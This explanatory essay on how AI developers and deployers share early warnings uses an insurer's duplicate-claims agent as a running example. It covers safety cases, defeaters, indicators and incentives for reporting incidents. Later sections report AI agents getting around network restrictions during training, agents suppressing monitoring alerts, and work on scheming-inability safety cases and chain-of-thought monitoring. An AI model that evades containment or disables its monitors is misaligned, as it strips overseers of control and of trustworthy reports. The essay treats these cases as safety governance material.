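If the rest of the contract resembles the standard terms, the insurer probably bears the last $24,000, since it had promised to check outputs. It would then bear a total of $36,000 and the developer $24,000, before any repayments from the people who received the duplicates. Without element 9, the insurer could easily have borne the whole $60,000. The clerk's three-day delay cost the insurer $12,000, which is a reason to teach staff when to speak up, but not to discipline her.

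The calculation assumes that both firms would have acted as quickly on 3 March as they did on 6 March. A real developer might argue that two complaints would not have persuaded it to restore the old version, as the insurer's 40 cases did. The clause limits the dispute to that question, and the firms can take months to settle it while the agent works correctly.

### What two firms cannot sign away

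Suppose again that the update also made the agent refuse valid claims, this time from ten policyholders before 6 March. The policyholders keep all their rights, and the clause can decide only which firm ultimately pays what they recover.

The law limits what the two firms can agree between themselves. Under English law, for example, a business cannot use a contract term to exclude its liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. A joint meeting does not pause a regulator's deadline, so someone at the meeting should be responsible for checking whether one is running. The contract should also state that employees remain free to report to the authorities.

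Firms can, however, add to an outsider's rights. Since 1999, English law has let the parties to a contract give an outsider the right to enforce one of its terms, and American courts recognise similar rights if the parties clearly intended them. The insurer and the developer could promise that anyone whose claim the agent wrongly refused will receive a written explanation and a review by a person within ten days of the error being found. The ten policyholders could enforce that promise without proving who made the mistake, provided the insurer publishes the promise where they will see it.

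## How a warning changes a safety case

After the joint test, the insurer and the developer still have to decide when the agent may again pay claims without a clerk checking each one. That depends on why the insurer originally thought this was safe. A safety case puts those reasons in writing, so when a warning arrives both firms can see which ones still hold.

Safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain their decisions to develop or deploy a system. A deployer can write one too, and the insurer's might fit on a page.

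| Part | Meaning | The insurer's case | Who can support it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main claim | What the firm says is true | "Duplicate claims are rejected", meaning that the agent approves no more than 4% of them | Insurer |
| Evidence | Facts that support a claim | Before launch, the agent wrongly approved 10 of 500 old duplicates (2%) | Insurer |
| Supporting claim | A claim that the main one needs | "Model behaviour is stable between announced versions" | Developer |
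| Argument | The reasoning that joins evidence to claim | The test result still applies, because the model has not changed since the test | Both |
| Assumption | Something taken as true without evidence | The agent's lookup of past claims returns the full history | Insurer |

Ten errors in 500 make it unlikely that the true error rate is above 4%, but only for the version that the insurer tested. To apply the result to the version running today, the insurer needs the supporting claim that the model has not changed since the test. Its only evidence for that claim is that the developer has not announced a change, which is weak evidence unless the developer always announces its changes.

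### What the 40 duplicates do to both cases

A *defeater* is a fact that, if true, breaks a step in a safety case. When the clerk shows her manager 40 stopped payments, the main claim is clearly in doubt, but nobody yet knows which step beneath it has failed. The lookup may be returning incomplete records, which would defeat the assumption, or the developer may have changed the model, which would defeat the supporting claim. The date of the unannounced update and the result of the joint test show that the model changed, which defeats the claim that "model behaviour is stable between announced versions". The 500 tests were sound, but they were run on a version of the model that the insurer was no longer using.

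The insurer may have been partly reassured by having the clerk as a second safeguard. The firms now know of 55 duplicates that the agent approved. She stopped 40 of them (73%), and the other 15 went out. If the safety case relied on her, that part needs revision as well.

The developer's safety case has a different gap. The developer presumably argued that the update did not worsen the uses its customers depend on, and supported this with internal tests. If those tests included no duplicate claims, they did not cover the insurer's use. NIST and its partner agencies observe that near misses may reveal gaps in controls, and this one revealed a gap at each firm.

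The developer adds comparisons between records to its tests before each release, and stops claiming stability unless it announces every change that could affect behaviour. The insurer replaces a claim it could never check with three that it can: its agent runs on a dated version of the model, the insurer repeats its 500 tests before moving to another version, and the insurer tests a small sample every week in between. The weekly sample is needed because a dated version does not protect against faults in the servers that run it.

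### Recording defeaters

Reviewers of AI safety cases already keep lists of defeaters. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that a model could not cause severe harm in a particular internal setting, even if it had aims its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), two members of an outside team examined separate branches of the argument and then criticised each other's work. They labelled every defeater with the number of the claim it challenged and, where they could, recommended a repair.

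Some of these defeaters concern logic. DeepMind's argument treated the lack of either stealth or situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances) as enough to prevent severe harm. The reviewers objected that a model with stealth alone could still do harm if its input contained the information it needed, and they recommended showing that the model lacks both. They also noticed that one claim omitted the limited setting to which its reasoning applied. "Duplicate claims are rejected" has the same defect because it doesn't specify the model version or the prompt.

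*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adds a status and a severity to each entry. One defeater, rated high and still unresolved, is that an AI may act faster than its overseers can respond, however visible its actions are. Another matters much less now because stricter mechanisms have replaced the assumption it broke. According to the paper, an open defeater shows where the case needs more evidence or argument and should not be read as a sign that the case will fail.

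A claim in a safety case can survive when an assumption beneath it turns out to be false. OpenAI monitors its models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering, for signs of misbehaviour. Its policy is not to score that reasoning during training, because a model might learn to write reasoning that merely looks good. The company discovered that some of its automated graders had seen the reasoning. According to *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, the evidence made OpenAI less concerned about these particular incidents, though it still expects that enough grading of this kind would make monitoring less reliable. It kept the policy and promised better internal processes. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, a reviewer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with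 OpenAI's argument.

That is a good example of how to handle a broken assumption, because OpenAI published its evidence and an outsider checked it. A deployer would also want to know which models the lapse affected. A second-hand post, *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, lists GPT-5.4 Thinking, several GPT-5 Instant models and the GPT-5.3 to 5.4 mini models as affected, and GPT-5.5 as unaffected. With such a list, a firm can tell within minutes whether its own safety case needs another look.

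### Indicators that show when a claim has stopped being true

Because a clerk was paying attention, the insurer learned that its claim was false. Engineers of self-driving cars have a more systematic method. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, calls for *safety performance indicators*. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, its principal author, describes an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. When a car maker claims that its car keeps a safe distance from pedestrians, the indicator is how often the car comes closer than the limit. If that happens more often than the threshold allows, the claim is false even if nobody has been hurt. Average journey time isn't a safety performance indicator because no safety claim depends on it.

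The insurer could slip 50 known duplicates into the agent's work every Friday, with payment blocked, and raise an alarm if the agent approves five or more. If the true error rate is still 2%, a false alarm will occur about once every six years. If the rate has jumped to the 31% that the joint test found with the old prompt, an alarm is almost certain the first time. The test would have detected the effect of the 23 February update on 27 February, a week before the clerk spoke to her manager. It is much slower to detect gradual drift. At an error rate of 6%, which already breaks the insurer's claim, an alarm would take five to six weeks on average. The insurer can shorten that by using more test cases or combining several weeks' results.

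Cârlan and colleagues applied the idea to general-purpose AI in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). In other industries, firms typically write a safety case before deployment and seldom update it, partly because updating by hand is expensive. The paper proposed software that ties claims to current data about the system, so that when the data change, people can find the affected claims and revise the case with some automated help. The demonstration used a template for a case about cyberattack abilities, so it did not show how the method would perform in a company with a live product. Cârlan and colleagues also stressed that the original argument still has to be right.

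An indicator can measure only a failure that somebody thought of in advance. The insurer planted duplicates because it thought the agent might miss some. Reports of near misses reveal failures that nobody thought of, and each one may suggest a new indicator. The developer can then offer it as a test to every customer with a similar agent.

### OpenAI's proposal of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI set out what a developer should write down before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models behave in unexpected ways at each new level of capability.

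The fullest account of the procedure is Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news summary. After the team finishes its safety case, another employee looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent with an independent view of the risk, which the team must answer. A research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. The leaders responsible for the run are held accountable for the case in their performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. If anyone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company must immediately start a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

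The last rule gives a warning a definite effect, and a developer could apply it to news from deployers too. Under another provision, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a company should be able to identify every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models, so that it can undo the effects. A similar record of which customers used which version, and when, would help a developer pass such news on.

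The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the proposed guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the company or by customers. They would therefore not have applied to the insurer's agent.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls the proposal a good aspirational list that could be improved. He doubts that carrying out all of it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He also worries about the habit of listing risks, presumably because a list cannot include a risk that nobody has foreseen. He wants a model's attempt to count as an incident even if a control stops it. A company that followed his advice would treat near misses as incidents when it revised its safety case.

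OpenAI also proposed that affected third parties be told as soon as possible, which would have changed its handling of the Medicare case. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the company identified the access on 11 August. OpenAI therefore took 54 days to find the problem and another 30 to tell the Australian government, 84 days in all.

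### How far developers revise their cases after an incident

The clearest example comes from OpenAI. Eight days before the proposal, an agent in training had got around the company's network restrictions. According to Mediafax's summary of the incident report, staff had taken some alerts as harmless because the agent had not found what it was looking for, although its requests had reached outside services. The monitor flagged the September event within about 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, yet the run continued for about two and a half hours. These facts are much like defeaters, since they contradict two claims that a safety case would have made, that alerts show whether containment has held and that an alert leads promptly to a stop.

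OpenAI's repairs match the failures. It added blocking controls at two independent levels, each of which should be enough on its own, and revised its procedures for stopping a run. It will not put the model back into training. It also told dozens of outside organisations that its agents had bypassed controls on their systems or affected them in other unwanted ways. It is continuing a review that will take several months.

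By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and from there to customers. The post concludes from the Hugging Face breach that sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off environment) is not enough by itself for highly capable models, which amounts to withdrawing the claim that it was.

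Published safety documents have also changed. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its safety framework. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes OpenAI's commitment under EU rules to reconsider the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and to revise them if further training or new integrations raise the risk. The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by giving serious incidents and near misses as examples of events that should lead to an update.

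These documents record new safeguards, procedures and policies. None of them goes through a safety case claim by claim to show which claim an incident defeated and which one replaced it. A deployer can learn from them that OpenAI has become more careful, but not whether a particular statement the deployer relied on in June was still true in October. Of the texts discussed here, the reviews of safety cases come closest to providing that record, and people outside the company wrote the DeepMind review.

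### Writing a warning that the other firm can use

The sender can leave the cause blank in a first notice. To be useful for a safety case, the notice should also cover four things, which the sender can add as they become known.

| Item | The insurer's notice, updated after the joint meeting | The developer's notice to other customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim affected | "Model behaviour is stable between announced versions" is in doubt | "The update of 23 February did not change how the model compares records" is in doubt |
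| Versions and settings | The general model name, the current prompt, and errors since at least 3 March | Anyone using the general model name since 23 February; customers on the earlier dated version are unaffected |
| Interim limit on use | No automatic payments until the old version is running, then a clerk checks the held payments | Check by hand, or return to the old version, wherever an agent pays money after comparing records |
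| Evidence needed to lift it | The new version approves no more than 10 of the 500 duplicates from the original test | Results of the joint test, and a new release test that covers comparisons between records |

A warning can name the affected claim before anyone knows the cause. The insurer can write that stability is in doubt while its own prompt might still be the cause, without admitting fault. Naming the claim also helps the developer identify which other customers to consider, because anyone who relied on the same claim has the same problem, whatever their industry.

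A firm can name the claim that a warning affects only if it knows which claims the other firm relies on. The developer could publish a short numbered list of claims it is willing to support, such as "we announce every change that may affect behaviour" or "we keep each dated version running for at least 60 days after announcing its retirement". Each deployer would tick the claims its safety case needs. If 400 of 5,000 customers had ticked a claim about comparing records, the developer could warn only those 400.

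The interim limit should be narrow enough that people will respect it. Switching off the whole agent would stop the duplicates, but it would also stop the work the agent still does well, and a manager under pressure may then quietly switch it back on. Limiting payments is enough here. Their contract settles who pays for the extra clerk.

The firms should agree on what evidence would justify lifting the limit before they see any results, so that neither can change the standard afterwards. In the joint test, the rewritten prompt brought wrong approvals by the new version down to 2%, or 32 of 1,600 runs. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the runs came from only 80 claims, and one claim that the agent approves every time would account for 20 of the 32. The firms should therefore look at the results claim by claim. They also wrote the new prompt while looking at the 40 known failures,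 so it was bound to do fairly well on those. The 500 duplicates from before the launch make a fairer test, provided nobody used them to write the prompt.

OpenAI has set and lifted limits in a similar way. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures in a long-running model that OpenAI's tests before internal use had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, gave users more visibility and control, and then restored limited access. A month later, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, it kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had validated its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment. OpenAI's statement gave no figure that would show when it had met these conditions.

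### Checking controls before resuming

The October key practices from NIST and its partner agencies include a recovery stage, summarised by National Law Review. An organisation should rebuild from verified versions of the model, code and tool settings. Before restarting, it should confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions, permissions and shutdown mechanisms all work. It should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. It should then record the decision to resume, the remaining risk it has accepted, and the lessons in a report.

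The insurer's errors probably fall outside the agencies' definition of a control incident, but the sequence suits them well. The insurer goes back to a known prompt and a dated model version, checks that the payment hold works, replays the 40 duplicates and records who decided to resume. The replay shows only that the repair catches the failure that already happened. To catch new failures, the insurer depends on the fresh test cases and the Friday indicator.

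Replay also helps a firm when the cause remains unknown. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for why its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and promised additional reviews and stricter requirements. An organisation in that position can't claim to have removed the cause, but it can claim that agents can no longer change the alerts, and test that claim. TechRadar's contributor from Mitiga similarly advises deployers to keep records where the agent cannot reach them and to treat the agent's account of itself as a claim rather than evidence.

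### Three objections

Safety cases can become paperwork. In the best-known example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case, drawn up by the manufacturer BAE Systems, was full of errors. BAE Systems had left roughly 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and the people involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. A hot-air duct on another Nimrod had ruptured in November 2004, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been taken as a warning.

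The advice that an open defeater only shows where more evidence is needed holds when the defeater is first recorded, but the review gives a reason to be careful with it after that. If the entry is still open a year later and the aircraft is still flying, the list has become a way to avoid deciding. Every open defeater of a serious claim should therefore have an interim limit, a named owner and a date. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases that were short, easy to understand and written by the people who run the system, and the insurer's single page would meet that standard better than a consultant's binder. An easy way to check whether a safety case is only paperwork is to ask the firm which claim it last withdrew, and why.

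No format can make a company care about the answer. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and argued in October that AI firms are not "nearly careful enough". The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he blames the culture, including a sprint from launch to launch, more than any missing rule. OpenAI replies that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. The proposed dissents, vetoes and performance reviews are at least meant to change employees' incentives, though the people with the vetoes are also under pressure to launch.

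A second worry is that a written case supplies evidence of fault. An entry that reads "unresolved, high severity" would interest the lawyer of the policyholder with the damaged roof, and courts may well be able to obtain it. But even without a safety case, the stopped payments and a clerk's memory of them would be evidence. A dated record showing that the safety case's claim failed on Friday morning and that payments stopped by early afternoon is probably the insurer's best defence. Keeping a record hurts a firm that wrote down a serious defeater and carried on without a limit, and it is hard to see why such a firm should be protected.

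The third difficulty is that deployers rarely see the developer's case. Developers have fair reasons to withhold it, since a full case would describe the weaknesses of their safeguards and perhaps unreleased models. OpenAI's proposal opens the case to internal overseers and auditors, and does not mention customers. The car industry has a similar problem when a supplier designs a part before knowing which car it will go into. Under the safety standard ISO 26262, the supplier documents its assumptions about how the part will be used, and the car maker checks whether they hold in its own vehicle. An AI developer could do the same with its numbered list of claims, stating the assumptions behind each one and whether it currently stands, is under review or has been withdrawn. The insurer would never read the developer's case, but on the morning of 6 March it could have looked up the one claim it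 depended on. If the developer had acted on its two complaints, the insurer would have found that claim under review.

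## What makes early reporting worth a company's while

When the insurer's supplier received its second complaint about duplicate claims on 2 March, it told nobody. Its staff may have been careless, or they may have judged that staying silent would cost less than reporting. Laws, contracts and insurance can change both costs, and a short calculation gives an idea of how much the costs have to change for reporting to be worthwhile.

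### The developer's calculation

The figures in this example are invented and in thousands of dollars. If the developer warns the customers who use its model for similar work, it spends 50 on support staff who answer questions and help people return to the old version. It also expects to pay 200 in claims, many of them from customers who would otherwise never have connected their losses with the update, which brings the total to 250. If the developer says nothing, there is a 20% chance that somebody traces the errors to the update, which would cost it 1,000 in claims, legal fees and lost customers. The expected cost of silence is therefore 200, so silence is cheaper by 50.

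| Arrangement | Cost of warning | Cost of silence at a 20% chance of discovery | Cost of silence at a 5% chance | Warning is cheaper if the chance of discovery exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No special terms | 250 | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| Claims after a warning fall to 50 | 100 | 200 | 50 | 10% |
| A firm found to have kept silent pays 500 more | 250 | 300 | 75 | 17% |
| Both changes | 100 | 300 | 75 | 7% |
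| Both, and an earlier fix saves the developer 60 | 40 | 300 | 75 | 3% |

At a 20% chance of discovery, either change alone makes the warning cheaper than silence. At 5%, even both together don't, because a warning costs 100 and silence costs 75. Forgiving every claim without adding the penalty would only make the two equal, since the developer would spend 50 on support to avoid an expected loss of 50. The penalty alone would have to exceed 4,000 to make the warning cheaper. When discovery is unlikely, the warning has to benefit the developer in some other way, such as by saving it 60 if customers' examples help its engineers fix the fault sooner. With that saving and the lower claims, the warning costs 40, which is less than the 50 that silence costs without the penalty.

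Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, studied a similar choice, in which someone who has broken a rule can confess to an authority or stay quiet. Suppose the authority catches one offender in five and fines those it catches 1,000. An offender who stays quiet then pays 200 on average. If the authority charges 199 to anyone who confesses, confessing is cheaper, and breaking the rule still costs almost as much as before. The authority saves the expense of finding the people who confess, and they exchange the risk of a large fine for a small certain one.

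In this model, a discount for reporting only has to bring the cost of reporting just below the expected cost of staying silent. If the chance of discovery is 20%, the developer's claims would have to fall below 150, not all the way to 50.

The model fits two firms less well in other ways. An authority can set both the fine and the discount, but the claims against the developer belong to its customers, and nobody can discount them without the customers' consent or a change in the law. The model also assumes that the offender knows what it did. After two complaints, the developer might put the chance that its update is at fault at 30%. If it gave a warning, it would pay the 50 for support either way and the 200 in claims only if the update was at fault, an average of 110. Silence would cost an average of 60, which is 30% of 200. A warning would then cost nearly twice as much as silence, compared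 with a quarter more when the developer was sure.

Companies are therefore most tempted to withhold the doubtful early notices that would do the most good. Cutting the fixed cost of a warning reduces that temptation. If a two-line notice to the 400 customers with similar agents costs 10 to send and support, and claims fall to 50, a doubtful warning costs 25 on average, compared with 60 for staying silent.

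Penalties also have less effect on small firms, unless the firm is cautious enough to pay extra to avoid ruin. A developer with only 600 to lose can't lose 1,000, so its expected cost of silence at a 20% chance of discovery is 120. These sums leave out the losses of customers who never find out why their agents went wrong, so a developer could calculate correctly and still make the wrong choice for everyone else.

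### Leniency for companies that report themselves

American environmental law offers a discount of this kind. Under its Audit Policy, the Environmental Protection Agency can waive the part of a penalty that reflects the seriousness of a violation if the company finds the violation through its own systematic checks, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it, generally within 60 days. The agency can still recover whatever the company gained by breaking the rule, so that violations aren't profitable.

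In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report themselves under the policy if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and if they received immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Both factors seem to matter, since recent enforcement presumably makes a company think discovery is more likely, and immunity lowers the legal risk of reporting. The comparison can't entirely rule out that the facilities regulators pursued had more violations to report. In a later paper, Toffel and Short found that companies that reported themselves and committed to policing their own operations went on to improve their compliance.

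Cartels, in which competitors secretly agree on prices, are an even clearer case. The US Justice Department had offered leniency to cartel members since 1978, but prosecutors had wide discretion over who received it, and about one company a year applied. In 1993 the department made leniency automatic for the first company to come forward before an investigation had begun, and applications rose to more than one a month. Staying silent had become riskier because another member could confess first, and a company that did come forward first could now be certain of leniency. A lawyer deciding whether to let an early warning go out would value that certainty too, but the federal task force's November 2026 advice to regulators does not yet provide it.

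These schemes deal with violations that a company reports to an authority, whereas an early warning goes to a customer and usually concerns a fault that breaks no law.

### Cyber threat sharing after 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits for passing on indicators of an attack, so it should have produced a lasting rise in sharing if legal risk were the main reason companies kept quiet. The government opened a free service, Automated Indicator Sharing, through which members exchange these indicators by machine. The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General audits the service, and the office's 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, gives the number of members and of the indicators and defensive measures they shared.

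| Year | Members | Indicators and measures shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 104 | Not given |
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Membership tripled in four years and then fell back to where it had started, although the legal protection stayed in force throughout. The protection may well have been necessary, since nobody knows how many companies would have joined without it, but it was not enough to keep them as members. Mondaq's *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works But Barriers Remain* reports that competitive and legal concerns continued to hold back private companies, so the protection had not fully reassured them.

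The recovery in 2024 depended on a single private company, which joined that March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all members. The collapse in 2022 happened because a federal partner had stopped sharing, according to FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. The inspector general reports that this partner had previously contributed about nine million indicators and measures. Most members seem to have joined to receive information, which is easy and requires no disclosure.

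The information they received was often hard to use. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found limited progress on quality even as membership grew, and Defense One (2022) quotes its finding that most indicators lacked the context decision makers needed to act. A security team can do little with an internet address if the report doesn't say what the attacker did there. The private members who answered the inspector general's later questions called the service useful, but only 10 of the 135 members approached replied, and companies that still found the service worthwhile were probably more likely to answer.

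Running the service costs about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 per member in 2024. By its own account, the federal agency that runs it has had better results from a scheme that notifies individual organisations of specific weaknesses in their systems. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) cites the agency's figures of more than 7,600 organisations notified and more than 3 million weaknesses repaired. These figures don't show how many of the repairs would have happened anyway. Still, an organisation that receives a notice about its own system has an obvious reason to read the next one, and the same should be true of a warning that gives a model version and a date.

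The membership figures cover only one government channel, so they do not show that sharing as a whole declined. Companies also exchange indicators through industry groups and privately, and some members may have left because they had found something better.

### Telling patients, and merely protecting an apology

A doctor who tells a patient about an error may prompt a lawsuit that the patient would never have considered. Hospitals have tried two approaches to this problem, which is much like the developer's.

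Thirty-nine American states and the District of Columbia have passed apology laws, which stop a patient from using a doctor's apology as evidence at a malpractice trial. Legislators hoped that more doctors would apologise and fewer patients would sue. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi tested this in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), using the records of a large malpractice insurer. The records covered 90% of the providers in one specialty, which included both surgeons and non-surgeons (Commins, *Apology Not Accepted*, 2019). The laws made no difference for surgeons, but for non-surgeons they increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment.

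A likely explanation is that patients often know when an operation has gone wrong but may have no idea that a doctor missed a diagnosis until the doctor apologizes. The law keeps the apology out of court, but the patient now knows what to look for and can prove the error in other ways. McMichael (2019) concluded in a separate article that states that want the benefits of apologies should look to other policies.

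Ho and Liu reached a different result on the size of payments. According to the review *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, they found that payments to patients were $32,342 (13%) lower in states with apology laws. They used a national database that contains only cases in which a patient was paid, so it would not show how many patients had sued and lost, or whether the laws had led more people to sue.

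Some hospitals went much further than an apology by setting up a *communication-and-resolution programme*. The hospital tells the patient what happened, investigates and explains what it finds. If its care fell short, it apologises and offers compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. The University of Michigan's health system was an early example. A before-and-after study published in 2010 found that, per 100,000 patient encounters, new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month (36%) and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. But malpractice claims were falling across Michigan for part of that period, and the study had no comparison group.

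*Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) later compared four Massachusetts hospitals that had adopted a communication-and-resolution programme with matched hospitals that had not. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four. Other measures did not change significantly, and liability trends did not worsen at any of the four. PSNet, a patient-safety website, calls the analysis the most robust to that date in its summary of the paper. The results are more modest than Michigan's, as one would expect from a study that allows for what was happening elsewhere.

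Mello, Kachalia and colleagues (2017) found in *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism* that in 91% of cases the patient did not qualify for compensation under the programme's rules. The median payment to those who did was $75,000, and only 5% of all cases led to a malpractice claim or lawsuit. Most of these disclosures therefore led to an investigation and an awkward conversation, but no payment.

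In an AI contract, a clause saying that a warning admits nothing resembles an apology law, because the recipient still has a newly discovered loss and every reason to claim. A developer follows the hospitals' approach more closely if it sends the warning with a repair, the dates customers need for checking their own records and an agreed way of sharing the loss. Doing so might reduce the 200 in expected claims in the calculation. Business customers may be less forgiving than patients, though, since they have legal departments and don't have the personal conversations that can soften a patient's response. The hospitals in these studies had also chosen to adopt the programmes and followed the rules, so a reluctant company might not do as well.

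The review *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims* includes five studies of communication and resolution, three of which found fewer claims. It groups apology laws with fuller programmes, so this tally is weak evidence for either one alone.

Fewer claims do not necessarily mean fewer injuries. Fierce Healthcare's *Study* reports experts' warnings that nobody had yet shown a direct link between the programmes and safer care. Hickson, Boothman and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths*, argue that the programmes' real purpose is safety, because an investigation that does not have to wait for litigation can uncover problems that a legal defence would leave unexamined. Boothman has an interest in this argument because he advises hospitals on these matters, but it is plausible.

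Even good financial results have not made disclosure routine. A conference abstract in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* described the programmes in 2017 as still the exception. Benjamin and Gallagher (2026), in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, write that 25 years of experience have shown how hard it is to tell patients the truth reliably, partly because people play down what went wrong and hope the problem will go away. An expected-cost calculation leaves out that hope, and a manager at the developer who shares it may never compare 250 with 200.

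### Which incentives exist for AI

Gailmard and colleagues examined 11 American reporting systems for drugs, vehicles, aviation, computer security and AI. They recommend initially requiring AI developers to report only narrowly defined, severe events, and letting them report anything milder voluntarily. A broad duty would flood the agency with trivial reports, as Wei and Heim also warn. Voluntary reports alone would be incomplete, because firms under-report even when the law protects them. The agency could widen the duty as it learned what the reports were useful for, as the Food and Drug Administration did with one of its drug-monitoring schemes.

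The duty gives companies more to lose by staying silent about severe events, while the voluntary channel has to succeed by keeping the burden of reporting low and making reports useful. Gailmard and colleagues suggest a safe harbour for companies that report promptly and openly and have not been wilfully negligent. They would also reward reporters with access to pooled data, benchmarks or technical help. They say NASA's aviation scheme shields reporters from civil liability, but the waiver in the FAA's circular covers only the FAA's own penalties, so the legal protection is harder to arrange than their comparison suggests.

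They also acknowledge that the number of reports means little without knowing how much people use each model. A developer with ten times the traffic will probably have about ten times the reports. Publishing raw counts would make honest reporting more damaging for the largest developers, so an agency should publish the number of reports relative to usage or no figures at all.

Companies have a reason to report early if only contributors receive the findings. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that many attacks that work on one model also work on others. One developer's discovery therefore saves its rivals the expense of finding the problem themselves. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported body, announced that its member companies had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying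 capabilities. The agreement may prove valuable, but deployers such as the insurer are not part of it.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rule that only developers who share safety information may receive it. Participants would learn about one another's risks, incidents and safeguards, while commercially sensitive details of how they trained their models would go only to governments. The rule addresses the problem that seems to have weakened the government's cyber service, whose members could read everything without contributing. However, firms could submit worthless reports to keep their access.

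A developer could run a smaller version for its own customers. Each month, deployers that reported their near misses would get an anonymized list of what other customers had found in the same model version, along with test cases to run. The insurer would have learned of the two earlier complaints this way. New customers would need to receive the list for a period without reporting anything, since they have the most to learn but no near misses to share yet.

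Underwriters who sell liability insurance to developers and deployers have some influence over them, but at present they rarely use it. Trout and colleagues say that most of the risk from AI agents falls under "silent coverage", existing policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. An underwriter that has not noticed the risk does not ask about near misses. They also note that nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey said they had mature oversight of autonomous agents. The two surveys covered different people and different questions, so the gap is only suggestive.

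Trout and colleagues want underwriters to build a shared database of incidents and to price policies partly on tests of how the insured system performs. They cite the Closed Claims Project, which pooled American malpractice claims and used them to make medical practice safer. They also recommend that governments require disclosure of severe incidents and set up a voluntary, anonymous database at NIST. Gailmard and colleagues propose something similar. Trout's employer sells AI insurance and would benefit from the data, but the agreement between the two proposals still lends them some support.

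A common feature of liability insurance could encourage early reporting right away. Many policies cover only claims made during the policy year, but let the policyholder notify the underwriter of a problem that might lead to a claim. The old policy then covers that claim even if it comes two years later. A developer that notifies its underwriter of two suspicious complaints in March is protected even if the underwriter excludes AI losses at the next renewal. Underwriters could ask developers to send the same notice to affected customers, or at least not penalise them for doing so.

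Buyers with bargaining power can require early reporting, as American defence contracts do. A standard clause gives contractors 72 hours to report a cyber incident affecting certain sensitive information, and makes them impose the same duty on subcontractors that handle it. Under the accompanying rules, a report is not by itself evidence that the contractor's security was inadequate. Contractors therefore have a reason to report, since they can lose the contract if they don't, and reporting is less risky for them. A health service or ministry buying an AI system could ask for the same terms, and the supplier might find it simpler to offer them to all its customers.

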